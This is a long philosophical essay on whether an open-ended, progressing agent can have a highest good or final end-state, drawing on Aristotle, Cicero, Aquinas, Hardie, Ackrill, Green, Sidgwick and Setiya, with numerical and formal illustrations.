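# Can there be a highest good or a final end-state for an agent that keeps progressing?

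## What would a highest good or an end-state be?

The highest good, or *summum bonum*, is the good that no other good surpasses. On the classical view, all action ultimately aims at it. Philosophers since antiquity have disagreed about what it is, proposing pleasure, virtue, knowledge and God. They have also disagreed about whether an agent that keeps progressing could have such a good, or could reach a final state with nothing left to improve. An agent here is anything that acts for the sake of ends, and the usual example is a human being.

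The question looks like a dilemma. If there is a highest good, an agent that reaches it cannot do better, so progress seems to stop there. If there is none, each gain leads only to another, and it is hard to say what the whole series is for. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, thought that desire with no final object would be "empty and vain". Thomas Hobbes, in the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners* in *Leviathan* (1651), denied that any greatest good exists and took happiness to be the passage of desire from one object to the next.

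### The Latin term and its two senses

The expression *summum bonum* is Roman. In Book I of *De Finibus*, written in 45 BC, Cicero has a speaker called Torquatus, who defends the Greek philosopher Epicurus, define the final good. Torquatus says it is "the End to which all other things are means", and is not itself a means to anything. He claims that all philosophers agree on this. They disagreed about what fits the definition, and Torquatus's own answer is pleasure. Cicero rejected that answer and attacks it after presenting the case for it.

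The Greek word behind the definition is *telos*, whose meaning had changed by Cicero's time. Aristotle used it to mean both an aim and a completion. He also ranked goods, with the lower ones serving the higher, and later writers came to use *telos* for the top of the ranking. This is why Cicero's full title is *De finibus bonorum et malorum*, "On the Ends of Goods and Evils", where the "ends" are the extreme points in both directions. The idea of a highest good therefore combines being an aim with being at the top of a ranking, and something can be one without being the other.

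Since Cicero, the expression "highest good" has also had a second sense. In the first sense, it is the aim to pursue consistently in order to live as well as possible. In the second, it is the essence of goodness, whatever makes all good things good. Plato's Form of the Good is the standard example. A person can believe in one without the other. An Epicurean holds that pleasure is the aim of life, but need not hold that pleasure is what makes a knife or a proof good. Aristotle wrote that even if a single good existed apart from all particular goods, no human being could achieve it, and he was looking for one that human beings could achieve. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas brought the two senses together again by identifying the highest good with God.

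### Ends, end-states and progress

A final end is something that an agent wants for its own sake and not for the sake of anything further. Aristotle observed that people choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of other things. They choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for themselves, and would do so even if nothing came of them, but they also choose them for the sake of happiness. They choose happiness only for itself. By his account, then, honour is not a final end, even though it is worth having in its own right.

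A final end can also be small. Someone who hums while washing up, just for the sake of humming, has a final end. But humming is not the highest good, because a highest good must also have nothing ranked above it.

An end-state is a condition after which no further improvement takes place. People can easily confuse it with an aim because English uses the word "end" for both. In *Physics*, Aristotle criticized a poet who wrote of someone, evidently a dead man, that he had now reached the end for which he was born. Aristotle called the line absurd because not every last stage is an end, "but only that which is best". Death is an end-state in the minimal sense that no improvement follows it, and so is a career that has settled into a routine nobody tries to change.

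An end-state can be full of activity, though it is easily confused with stillness. In Cicero, Torquatus describes the Epicurean ideal as a man who enjoys many vivid pleasures of body and mind, fears neither death nor pain nor the gods, and keeps his past pleasures fresh by recalling them. This man's lot "will not admit of further improvement", because Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its upper limit in the complete absence of pain, beyond which it can vary in kind but cannot grow. The man can therefore move from conversation to music to dinner, and do something else tomorrow, but nothing he does makes his life better than it already is. One may doubt the doctrine, since many people would say that a painless life with music is better than a painless life without it, but the picture is consistent.

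Progress is change for the better by some standard. If the Epicurean takes up the violin, he makes progress as a musician but none by the standard of pleasure. Some standards leave little room for progress. The ancient Stoics held that virtue is the only good and that it has no degrees. They compared the learner to a drowning man, who can't breathe just under the surface any more than he can at the bottom. By their standard, a student of virtue makes no gain until the last step, which brings all of virtue at once. An agent may also revise its standard after learning that it was measuring the wrong thing. Whether change under the revised standard still counts as progress is a separate problem.

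An open-ended agent is one whose improvement or learning has no last step. The definition doesn't require the agent to reach any particular level, so it may improve forever and still stay below some fixed level.

### Three questions in one

Whether a progressing agent can have a highest good involves three questions: whether a best condition exists, whether the agent can reach it, and whether reaching it would end the agent's progress. Aristotle's reply to Plato relies on the difference between a good existing and its being within reach. For Torquatus's happy man, the answer to all three questions is yes, if progress means improvement.

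A numerical example shows how the answers can differ. If a number represents the value of an agent's condition at step *n*, with higher numbers for better conditions, these are three of the ways the value could develop. In the first, it is min(*n*, 10), the smaller of *n* and 10. In the second, it is 10 − 10/*n*. In the third, it is *n*.

| Step *n* | min(*n*, 10) | 10 − 10/*n* | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
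| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.99 | 1,000 |

If the value at step *n* is min(*n*, 10), it rises by one at each step until step 10 and then stays at 10. Here 10 is the best value, and the agent stops improving once it gets there.

If the value at step *n* is 10 − 10/*n*, it rises at every step but never reaches 10. Each gain is smaller than the last. Moving from step 1 to step 2 adds 5, while moving from step 100 to step 101 adds about 0.001. Whether there is a best condition depends on which conditions are possible. If one worth exactly 10 is possible, it is the best, but the agent cannot reach it in any finite number of these steps. If the only possible conditions are those on the path, there is no best, because the next step is always better than the present one.

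The value increases without bound as *n* grows, so there is no best value or upper limit to reach.

The table uses the same standard throughout. At step 10 of min(*n*, 10), nothing scores higher by that standard, but an agent that then revised the standard might find it had much left to improve. An agent that has stopped improving also has not necessarily found the best. If it settled at 7 when 10 was open to it, it would still be in an end-state, like the man with the unchanging routine.

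Using these numbers also assumes that we can measure *how much* better one condition is than another, rather than only rank them. Replacing each value *v* in the last column with 10 − 10/*v* gives exactly the middle column and leaves every judgement of better and worse unchanged. So if we can only rank conditions, we can't distinguish value that approaches a limit from value that rises without limit. We can still distinguish the column for min(*n*, 10), because it has a highest value under any relabelling that preserves the order.

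### Best, unbeaten and least upper bound

A best option, or maximum in mathematical terms, is an available option at least as good as every other. There can be more than one. If step *n* has value min(*n*, 10), every step from the tenth onwards is a best option, because each has a value of 10.

A least upper bound, or supremum, is the smallest number that no value in a set exceeds. No value of 10 − 10/*n* exceeds 1,000, 12 or 10, so all three are upper bounds. The least upper bound is 10, because the sequence eventually passes any smaller number, such as 9.95 at step 201. The values of min(*n*, 10) have the same least upper bound, but here the agent attains it, at step 10. The values of *n* have no upper bound. When numbers measure the value of every option, a best option exists exactly when some option attains the least upper bound.

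Whether there is a highest good can depend on what counts as a separate option. Aristotle argued that if happiness were one good on a list with others, then happiness together with even the smallest further good would be more desirable than happiness alone, so happiness would not be the most desirable thing. He concluded that one should not count happiness as an item on the list.

An unbeaten option, or maximal element, is one that no other option beats. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so an unbeaten number is also the best. A separate term is needed when some options cannot be ranked against each other.

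Suppose a nurse who plays the viola has two job offers, one from a hospital near her parents and one from a touring orchestra. After thinking it over, she finds neither offer better, but she doesn't find them exactly equal either. An extra twenty pounds a month from the hospital would leave the choice just as hard, whereas it would settle a choice between equal offers. She then gets a third offer, from a hospital further away, which is clearly worse than the nearby hospital's because the work is the same but the pay is lower and the shifts are longer. Of the three offers, the nearby hospital's and the orchestra's are both unbeaten, meaning that no other offer is better, but neither is best, because neither is at least as good as the other.

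The nurse may not know her own mind, and more thought might turn up a ranking. But Aristotle gives some reason to take seriously the possibility that her options can't be ranked. He wrote that honour, wisdom and pleasure are all good in themselves, but that the account of what makes them good is different for each. This doesn't show that nobody can rank them, since one thing can be plainly better than another even when they are good for different reasons. But if there are real cases like the nurse's, they complicate the dilemma, because once she has joined the orchestra, none of her other offers would be an improvement, even though no offer is the best.

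### Two meanings of "coherent"

Calling a highest good a *coherent* aim for a progressing agent can mean either of two things. It can mean that one can describe an agent with this aim, and a world in which it succeeds, without contradiction. Or it can mean that the aim can guide action by favouring some of the agent's available choices over others.

An aim can be impossible to achieve and still help someone choose between attempts. It is logically impossible for a fraction to have a square of exactly 2, but a person looking for one can still compare candidates by how close their squares are to 2. The squares of 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414 are 1.96, 1.9881 and 1.999396, so each is a better attempt than the one before.

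The opposite failure is also possible. Value can rise forever with *n* without contradiction, but then there is no best step, so an agent who resolves to stop only at the best step never stops. Aristotle made a similar complaint about Plato's good. He expected knowledge of the human good to help people live, as a mark helps archers to aim. But he could not see how knowing the "good itself" would help a weaver or a carpenter do better work, or how it would help a doctor, who treats the health of particular patients. He considered the reply that such a good might serve as a pattern for recognising the goods within our reach, and found it somewhat plausible. But he objected that people who practise the arts and sciences all aim at some good, and none of them try to learn about this one.

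## Must everything an agent wants lead to one final end?

Aristotle's case for a highest good starts from ordinary work. People make bridles for riding, cavalrymen ride for the sake of victory, and the general who commands them serves the statesman. Aristotle ranked each end below the one it serves. He then argued, in the second chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that such chains cannot go on forever.

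### The regress argument

Many readers have taken the argument to run like this:

1. People choose some things for the sake of others.
2. If they chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain of reasons would go on without limit.
3. If the chain went on without limit, desire would be empty and futile.
4. Desire is not empty and futile.
5. So there is at least one thing that people do not choose for the sake of something else.
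6. So there is one end for the sake of which people choose everything else.
7. That end is the highest good.

Step 3 relies on the idea that a mere means appeals to an agent only because of what it leads to. Suppose a woman wants money only to buy a van, wants the van only to take a delivery job, wants the job only for some further thing, and so on without end. Then nothing in the series gives her a reason to want any of it.

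Coren (2018) argues in *Making Sense of the Sentence* that step 3 looks false as it stands, but defends it as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. A different example shows the difficulty. A man learns Italian to read Dante, reads Dante to understand medieval Florence, studies Florence to write about it, and so on without end, but he also enjoys every stage. He does everything for the sake of something else, but not only for that reason, so his desire is not empty.

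Step 2 also has a gap. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, points out that a finite chain has no last member if it forms a circle. Someone might work to pay for holidays, take holidays to rest, and rest to work. The Aristotle scholars Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe object that a person in such a circle could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas replies that such a person might also want some of it for its own sake. If he enjoys his holidays, his life has a point, even though he takes them partly for the sake of his work.

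The argument supports only a weaker conclusion than step 5. An agent whose desires are not empty must want at least one thing for its own sake, but it may also want that thing for the sake of something else.

### From every chain to one end

The best-known objection is to step 6. Peter Geach, in *History of a Fallacy* (1958), and Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), accused Aristotle of sliding from "every chain ends somewhere" to "there is one place where all chains end". Logicians call this a quantifier shift, because it reverses the order of "every" and "some". If P(*x*, *y*) means that people pursue *x* for the sake of *y*, and *y* ranges over things they want for themselves, the slide is from

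- ∀*x* ∃*y* P(*x*, *y*): for each pursuit there is some end that it serves

to

- ∃*y* ∀*x* P(*x*, *y*): there is some one end that every pursuit serves.

Even if everything an agent wants leads to some final end, it doesn't follow that everything leads to the same one. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* uses the translator Terence Irwin's comparison to roads, which all end somewhere but need not all end in the same place. Reeve, in notes to his own translation, compares the inference to concluding that there is one girl whom all boys love because each boy loves a girl. Likewise, a man may train to win races and learn Polish to talk to his grandmother, without wanting to do either for the sake of anything further.

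The inference from step 5 to step 6 is certainly invalid, but it is less certain that Aristotle made it. He wrote only that if there is some end that we want for itself and for whose sake we want everything else, and if we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, then this end is the highest good. Hardie's *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965) concludes that Aristotle was not trying to prove that there is only one such end. Green's *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* (2015) also takes the argument to be hypothetical. Chapter 7 supports this reading, because Aristotle allows there that action may have several ends.

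Ackrill (1980) objected to this defence in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (*eudaimonia* is Greek, usually translated as "happiness"). If Aristotle was merely supposing that everything has one end, his remark about the regress would be "absurdly placed and serve no purpose".

Vranas, building on a 1981 paper by Michael Wedin, finds a purpose for the regress argument. Suppose that people pursue everything for the sake of a single end, *a*. Then they pursue everything other than *a* for the sake of something else, so only *a* could be an end that they pursue for the sake of nothing further. The regress argument is meant to show that there is such an end. It follows that *a* is that end, and the only one. Without the regress argument, there might have been two ends, each pursued for the sake of the other, and Aristotle couldn't have spoken of *the* best good.

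This is valid, and it fits the text better than the alternatives. But it only shows that if there is an end for everything, there is exactly one. Aristotle still needs a reason to think there is such an end. His reason is that statesmanship directs the other arts and sciences, so its end includes theirs. Hardie replies that two activities can each serve the other. Riders use bridles, for example, and bridle-makers may ride to work. People also ride for fun. A city's trades therefore need not form a single hierarchy, and an individual's pursuits have even less reason to.

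Another defence reads the argument as advice. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026) claims that Aristotle was arguing that rational agents do better to organise their lives around a final end, and that "empty and futile" describes a poor use of practical reason, not an impossibility. This agrees with a passage Hardie quotes from the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle calls it "a sign of great folly" to live without such an organising end. On this reading there is no fallacy, but a person can have several unconnected final ends and is merely unwise to do so. Such people also seem to be common. Hardie thought that very few people are dominated by a single end, and offered Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel as exceptions.

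So nothing in the regress argument prevents an agent from having many final ends, finishing with one and taking up another.

Ackrill suggested treating several final ends as parts of one compound end. On this view, if the man wants both to win races and to talk to his grandmother, he pursues each for itself and also for the sake of the whole. Adding this premise makes the step from several final ends to one valid. But we learn nothing new about the man unless we can say what belongs in the whole and whether anyone could have all of it.

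### Completeness and self-sufficiency

One of Aristotle's two tests for the highest good in chapter 7 is that it must be complete, or final (*teleion*). Completeness comes in degrees. Honour is more complete than a flute, and happiness is complete without qualification because people never choose it for the sake of anything else.

It must also be self-sufficient, which Aristotle defines as what "on its own makes life desirable and lacking in nothing". He means enough for a person together with parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, not just for a solitary person, because he thinks human beings are born for citizenship.

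Here Aristotle refuses to count happiness as one good among others, because adding any other good would then improve on it. He relies on similar principles about addition elsewhere. In the *Rhetoric*, he writes that a larger number of goods is a greater good than a smaller number if the larger includes the smaller. In another passage, he recommends comparing two goods by adding each to the same third thing and seeing which whole is more desirable.

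The two tests seem to describe a life rich in many goods. But in Book X, Aristotle identifies the highest happiness with contemplation, the activity of thinking about truths one already understands, partly because it is self-sufficient. Brown (2022) explains in *Self-sufficiency in Aristotle* that this seems to conflict with Book I, where a self-sufficient good provides for a person along with family and friends. In Book X, the just man is less self-sufficient than the philosopher because he needs other people to treat justly, while the philosopher can contemplate alone. Some scholars look for one meaning that fits both books. Robert Heinaman, for example, takes self-sufficient happiness to have no necessary conditions outside itself and to be a means to nothing else.

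### Dominant and inclusive ends

Hardie introduced the terms scholars still use for this dispute. A dominant end is one supreme good, such as philosophy, to which a person gives priority over everything else. An inclusive end is made up of all the goods worth having, which the person tries to fit together. Hardie thought Aristotle had confused the two. In Hardie's view, the remark about adding goods should have led Aristotle to an inclusive end, but Aristotle's official answer was a dominant end. Hardie rejected that answer because he thought giving up all other goods to gain one "would be too high a price to pay even for philosophy," and so the best life could not consist in doing that.

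Ackrill defended Aristotle by arguing that Book I treats happiness as an inclusive end throughout. He distinguished a means from a part. Someone who plays golf on holiday does so for the sake of the holiday, but the golf is part of the holiday rather than a preliminary to it. Similarly, a person can value virtue and pleasure both for themselves and for the sake of happiness, because happiness consists of such activities. On this account, the most final end is never chosen for anything else because it "includes all final ends". Ackrill's reading explains the remark about addition well, since nothing is left to add. It fits less well with Book X, where Aristotle singles out contemplation.

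Richard Kraut, in *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989), argued instead that happiness consists only in excellent activity of reason, and that contemplation is the highest form of this activity. In his view, friends, health and honour are worth having but are not parts of happiness. Bauchan (2011), in *The Highest Good and the Best Activity*, reports Kraut's view that a life of practical virtue is happy in a secondary sense because it promotes contemplation. Bauchan himself prefers a mixed position, in which practical virtue is happiness in its own right and contemplation is a fuller form of happiness because people can sustain contemplation more continuously.

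Lear (2004) defends a single supreme good against the argument from self-sufficiency. She says that a self-sufficient life lacks nothing *for being happy*, which is different from lacking nothing that a person could desire. She explains the remark about addition by arguing that Aristotle leaves happiness off the list of goods because it is the standard for ranking them. Some scholars avoid the difficulty by translating the Greek to mean that happiness is the most desirable good taken singly, and that happiness together with a further good is more desirable still.

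### One more good

The choice between these readings matters for an agent that keeps progressing. If the highest good is inclusive, it holds every good worth having for its own sake. But another friend, language or understood theorem can be added to any life, however rich. By the principle in the *Rhetoric*, the enlarged life is better, so the original life did not hold every good. The same is true of the enlarged life and of each one after it.

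More formally, let *L* be the set of goods in a possible life. If for every such *L* there is another possible life that contains everything in *L* and at least one more good, then no possible life contains every good. An agent pursuing the inclusive end could always gain another good but never complete that end. Aristotle used the thought about addition to show that happiness must already contain everything, but if one more good can always be added, the same thought shows that no possible life contains everything.

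Human lives may not allow endless additions, because time is short and goods compete. Learning a fifth language may take evenings a person would have spent with her friends, so that she exchanges one good for another. There may then be a best mixture of goods for her, but even that would leave out the goods she had no room for. An agent with unlimited time has less need to make such exchanges, and there may be no best life among those open to it.

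One way to keep an inclusive end is to treat it as a plan, as Hardie sometimes does, to achieve one's aims, or at least the most important ones, as fully as possible. A person can follow a good plan from beginning to end without ever possessing every good. Hardie even notes that Hobbes's progress of desire from one object to the next could be planned. But an end of this kind gives much less guidance. By Hardie's own account, having an inclusive end leaves open how important each aim is, and even a decision not to plan counts as a minimal plan.

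One could instead say that a complete life needs every *kind* of good, not every instance. A life with friendship, knowledge, health and music would then be complete, and another friend would add nothing it lacked. But another friend still seems to make the life better, so anyone who takes this view must either deny that or accept that a complete life can improve. The list of kinds must also be fixed. If people can invent a new art that is worth having for its own sake, as they did with film, the invention can make a complete life incomplete.

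Lear's reading avoids the problem more easily. If happiness requires only that nothing is missing for being happy, it can be complete even though further goods remain available. Richardson (1992) has a related idea, that the ultimate end limits itself and is not a quantity to maximise. On either view, a progressing agent could have the highest good and go on gaining other goods, so the highest good would not be an end-state. But a condition better than the highest good would then be possible, because happiness with an extra good may be better than happiness alone.

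A dominant end avoids the argument because it is a single activity, not a total. A philosopher who contemplates has the supreme good whether or not she also learns to sail. But as Hardie complained, she may have to give up a great deal for it. The same problem of "more" can also arise within the activity itself. Aristotle says that a wiser philosopher contemplates better, so if wisdom has no limit, the dominant end has no best version either.

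Aristotle might reply that contemplation concerns what one already knows. He thought it reasonable that those who know pass their time more pleasantly than those who inquire. Hardie called this "a startling paradox". He pointed out that a golfer who loses has not wasted his day, and that crosswords would be a greater waste of time if we always finished them. He thought human beings need the pleasures of solving problems and learning something new. If he is right, a dominant end that excluded discovery would avoid the argument by leaving out part of what makes the activity worthwhile.

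### Aquinas on the last end

Aristotle's critics accuse him of treating two steps as one, but Aquinas argues for each separately. In *Man's Ultimate End*, the first question in the part of his *Summa Theologiae* on human action, he argues in one article that chains of ends must stop and in the next that each person has only one ultimate end.

Aquinas's regress argument concerns ends that have an essential order, where each depends on another for its power to attract. He distinguishes the order of intending from the order of carrying out. A sick man wants health, so he wants medicine, so he decides to walk to the pharmacy. He intends health first, but the walk is the first thing he does. Aquinas says that without an ultimate end nobody would desire anything, and that without a first step nobody would begin to act and deliberation would never finish.

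This shows only that each chain has a last end. Aquinas gives three further arguments that a person cannot have several ultimate ends at once. The most important uses a stronger definition, on which an ultimate end must satisfy all of a person's desire and leave nothing else to want. If the man with the races and the grandmother achieved only one of his two ends, he would still want the other, so neither is ultimate in this sense. Aquinas allows that an ultimate end may have parts. He says that philosophers who named pleasure, tranquillity, natural goods and virtue as the ultimate end took them together as one complete good.

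The argument avoids the quantifier shift, but it assumes that everyone wants a good that leaves nothing to be desired. A critic could say that people want particular things and have no such further aim. Aquinas holds that everyone wants their own perfection fulfilled, though he concedes that they agree only on this general idea, since some look for it in riches and others in pleasure.

He also argues that people want everything they want for the sake of the ultimate end. In his view this includes games, which contribute to the player's good by being pleasant or restful. He adds that a person doesn't need to keep the ultimate end in mind all the time, just as a traveller doesn't need to think of the destination at every step.

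Aquinas considers an objection close to the argument from one more good. For any number, reason can think of a greater one, and desire follows reason, so it seems there could be an endless series of ends. He replies that adding a unit to a number is incidental to that number, and that an endless series is possible among things connected only incidentally. In an older translation of the article, *Whether there is one last end of human life?*, he accepts "an accidental infinity of ends".

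This concession leaves considerable room for open-ended pursuit. A composer may write one quartet after another with no plan for a last one, as long as each has some appeal apart from the quartets that follow it. Her reasons for writing any one quartet then come to an end, even though the series has no last member. Aquinas rules out only the case in which she wants each quartet solely for the sake of the next.

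He still holds that she writes all of them for the sake of her ultimate end, which must be a good that leaves nothing to be desired, and no number of quartets could be that. He identifies this good with God, whom people attain by knowing and loving him. God is not a collection of goods, so adding another good would not make him more complete. This answer requires that such a good exist and be attainable. If it is, the composer can pursue endlessly many things on the way to it, but it is harder to see why she would write another quartet once she had attained it and had nothing left to desire.

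## Does reaching the highest good bring activity to a stop?

If the composer attained a good that left her nothing to desire, she might also seem to have nothing left to do, just as a builder stops building once the house is finished. Aristotle thought that some activities, including happiness, do not end when they reach their goal.

### Processes and complete activities

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle uses verb tenses to distinguish two kinds of doing. Someone who is seeing has already seen, and the same holds for understanding and thinking. But someone who is building a house has not yet built it, and someone who is learning a theorem has not yet learnt it. Building and learning are processes (*kineseis*), which aim at a result outside themselves and are incomplete until they reach it. Seeing is a complete activity (*energeia*), because it contains its goal at every moment. Aristotle's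 first example of a process is slimming, which has to stop at some point because people do it only to become thin.

He explains the contrast more fully in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, with the example of building a temple. Fitting the stones together is different from fluting the columns, and both are different from making the whole temple. The making is complete only at the final moment, or over the whole time it takes. By contrast, a visitor who sees the temple doesn't have to keep looking for her seeing to be complete. Aristotle says the same of pleasure, which doesn't have to last longer to be complete.

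Scholars often add two more tests. People can build a house quickly or slowly, but they can't see quickly or slowly, although they can be quick to notice something. Building also ends by its nature when it reaches its goal, whereas seeing can continue.

The result of the tense test depends on how we describe what someone is doing. A man halfway through listening to a string quartet has already heard music but has not yet heard the quartet. His listening is a complete activity if we describe it as hearing music, but a process if we describe it as hearing the quartet. Walking raises a similar question, because anyone who is walking has usually already walked some distance. Aristotle still counts walking as a process, because a walk goes from one place to another and walking half of a racecourse is different from walking all of it.

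In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle groups living well and being happy with seeing. He writes that we are happy and have been happy at the same time, and that otherwise happiness would have had to stop at some point, as slimming does.

Scholars disagree about whether this passage belongs where it now stands. Chame (2022), in *The Non-kinetic Origins of Aristotle's Concept of Ἐνέργεια*, reports that Burnyeat rejected its place in the book on philological and conceptual grounds, while Natali and Gonzalez have defended it. Chame finds the same distinction in the *Protrepticus*, one of Aristotle's early works. Aristotle also draws it in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, so the dispute gives little reason to doubt that he held the view. However, in Book 10 of the *Ethics* he uses the distinction to explain pleasure, and the passage that applies the tense test to happiness is the disputed one.

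### Having a good by doing it

Walking to Athens has what the Aristotle scholar Kosman called a "self-destructive character". *Dynamis and Energeia in Aristotle's Metaphysics* (2021) explains that the goal of walking to Athens is to no longer be walking there. If the highest good were a result of this kind, an agent that reached it would lose the pursuit that had occupied it.

If the highest good is a complete activity, attaining it means engaging in it. A person who wants to see the sea gets what she wants when she starts looking, and this gives her no reason to look away. Later in the same book of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle observes that sight has no product besides seeing, whereas the art of building produces a house as well as the act of building. Work on a house becomes unnecessary once the house is finished, but seeing has no product to finish.

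The effort to attain the good still ends when the agent attains it. A student stops learning Pythagoras's theorem once she knows it, and only then can she contemplate it. Likewise, the effort to become happy can end even if happiness continues. Aristotle also accepts that human beings tire and cannot sustain any activity continuously. But a philosopher who goes to bed has not completed her contemplation in the way a builder completes a house. She can resume it in the morning, and it will be as worthwhile as before.

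### The difficulty about a complete life

Aristotle seems to take back some of this in the *Eudemian Ethics*, his other major work on ethics. There he defines happiness as "the activity of a complete life in accordance with complete virtue". He adds that nobody can be happy for only a day, or as a child, and he approves of the Athenian statesman Solon's advice to call no one happy while alive. Most interpreters therefore take a complete life to be a whole lifetime, and some also require it to include every stage from childhood to old age.

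This reading leads to a difficulty, because Aristotle says in the same passage that the activity of what is incomplete is itself incomplete:

1. A life is complete only when it is over.
2. The activity of an incomplete life is itself incomplete.
3. So the activity of a person's life is incomplete for as long as the person lives.

Happiness would then resemble the temple, which is complete only when the work is done. But the builders can admire their temple afterwards, whereas a person whose happiness becomes complete at death has no time left to be happy. The conclusion also conflicts with the claim that people who are happy have already been happy. Elsewhere in the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that the soul's function is to produce living, which he treats as a use, like seeing, rather than a product, like a house.

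One reply rejects the first premise. On this reading, a life becomes complete when it reaches its best condition, which can happen well before death. Here, as in the *Physics*, Aristotle counts only what is best as an end, so death is not one. He can agree with Solon that people must reach their end before they are happy, but disagree about what that end is. Reaching completeness takes time, as learning a theorem does. After that, happiness is complete at every moment, and it doesn't have to last until death to count as happiness.

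A life might need time to become complete partly because friendship takes time. Aristotle thinks that happiness requires friends, and that nobody can make a true friend in a day because friends have to test each other's trust. A complete life may also require a suitable amount of other goods that virtue alone doesn't provide, such as enough wealth to act generously.

One objection is that complete virtue includes courage, temperance and justice, and nobody can exercise all of these at once. The reply relies on Aristotle's view that these virtues combine into one, nobility (*kalokagathia*). A noble person might exercise nobility in a single act, without needing an occasion for each of the other virtues.

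The remark about one day is harder to explain. If happiness is complete as soon as it begins, then someone who becomes happy on Monday and dies on Tuesday was happy for a day, which Aristotle says in the *Eudemian Ethics* is impossible. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that one day does not *make* a person happy, which may just mean that becoming happy takes longer. The reply assumes that he meant the same in the *Eudemian Ethics*, or at least that he held the stricter claim less firmly than his view of happiness as a complete activity. This assumption makes his theory more consistent, but it requires reading a plain sentence loosely.

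Whatever Aristotle meant, the difficulty depends partly on how the highest good is described, as in the example of the quartet. A person can be fully "living well" on a Tuesday afternoon, but nobody has finished "living a good life from beginning to end" until that life is over. So an agent can attain the highest good while still active if that good is living well, but not if it is a complete good life.

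### Aquinas on rest

Aquinas agrees that happiness is an activity, but he also holds that it leaves nothing further to seek. In *Question 3. What is happiness* of the *Summa Theologiae*, he distinguishes two senses of "end", the thing desired and the attainment of it. A miser's end is money in the first sense and the possession of money in the second. The last end of human beings is God in the first sense and the activity by which they attain God in the second.

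Aquinas says this activity belongs to the intellect, because wanting something doesn't make it present. If it did, a miser would have money as soon as he wished for it. The will desires an absent end and delights in it once it is present. Aquinas describes this delight as the will "resting" in the end.

Aquinas's argument that nothing is left to seek starts from curiosity. A man who sees an eclipse knows it must have a cause, and he keeps inquiring until he knows the nature of that cause. In the same way, people who know only that the world has a first cause still want to know what it is. Since nobody is perfectly happy while "something remains for him to desire and seek", Aquinas concludes that perfect happiness must consist in seeing the essence of God. Someone who doubts that there is a first cause, or that anyone could see its essence, has no reason to accept this conclusion. Even someone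 who accepts both might wonder why seeing the first cause would also satisfy the desire to write quartets. Aquinas answers that perfect happiness includes all goods through union with their source, and does not require each one separately.

For Aquinas, the will remains active even when it rests in the good it sought. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, he says that an animal stops pursuing a good once it has it, but the movement of its appetite continues, because the appetite now delights in the good it desired. In heaven, he says, human inquiry and longing end, but the mind remains united to God by "one, continual, everlasting operation".

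Aquinas measures earthly happiness by how nearly it approaches this continuity. He thinks perfect happiness is impossible in this life because people have to stop thinking to sleep and do other things. He ranks the active life below the contemplative life because it is busy with many things instead of one. Aristotle also thinks people cannot contemplate without a break, but he does not conclude that their real happiness must come after death.

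On Aquinas's account, activity therefore continues, but the search that preceded it ends. He holds that seeing God's essence directly satisfies the intellect, even though human beings and angels do not comprehend it as God does. But if there is always more in God than they have understood, it seems that they could want to understand more. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, held that desire for God never stops growing.

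### Green and Sidgwick on possessing a good

Aristotle's contemplation and Aquinas's vision of God are both goods that someone can have at a particular time. The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green thought that any chief good must be something an agent can possess. He used this requirement to argue against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the ultimate good, and in particular against the aim of having the greatest possible sum of pleasures. One pleasure is over before the next begins, so no one has the sum at any moment. Green himself identified the human good with self-realization, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* explains.

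Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, traces the objection through two of Green's works. Green first claimed that pleasant feelings cannot be added, apparently because they occur one after another. Sidgwick replied that hours and days also occur one after another, yet people add them without difficulty. Green later conceded that pleasures can be added in thought, but not in enjoyment. Sidgwick thought this conceded everything a hedonist needs, since no hedonist had ever expected to enjoy a lifetime's happiness all at once.

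Green also argued that an end can guide action only if it separates actions that bring people nearer to it from actions that do not. Nobody seems to get nearer to possessing a sum that nobody can possess. Sidgwick replied that this argument treats every end as a goal that people gradually approach and then reach all at once. He used "end" to mean only something rational to seek for its own sake, whether or not it comes in successive parts.

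Sidgwick is right that an end can guide choices without ever being present all at once. Suppose a woman is choosing between a concert on Friday and two walks. The concert would give her six units of pleasure and one unit of pain from tiredness on Saturday, for a balance of five. The walks would give her two units of pleasure each, for a total of four. She will never feel five units at once, but if she can measure her pleasures this way, she can still use the totals to choose the better plan.

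Green's objection still has some force against the idea that a person could *reach* the greatest sum and then enjoy it. On Aristotle's view, each pleasure is complete while it lasts, but a lifetime's total, like the temple, is not complete until the last part is in place. A hedonist can accept this by giving up the idea of a highest good that one attains and then has. Green's own alternative, self-realization, may have the same problem, since it could also take a whole life.

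### Telic and atelic activities

The philosopher Kieran Setiya applies a version of Aristotle's distinction to the dissatisfaction that some successful people feel in middle age. In *Midlife* (2017), he calls an activity telic if it aims at a final state that would complete it, as walking home does. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, has no such state, so people can stop doing it but cannot complete it.

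Setiya's categories don't exactly match Aristotle's. Aristotle counts walking as a process because walkers move from one place to another, whereas Setiya counts a stroll as atelic because the walker isn't trying to get anywhere in particular. But they agree about the problem with living only for results. A person who cares only about finishing projects doesn't yet have what she wants while she is working, and once she succeeds, the project is over. Setiya suggests that such people learn to value the atelic side of what they do. A historian can care about studying the past as well as finishing her book, and publishing the book doesn't end the study of the past.

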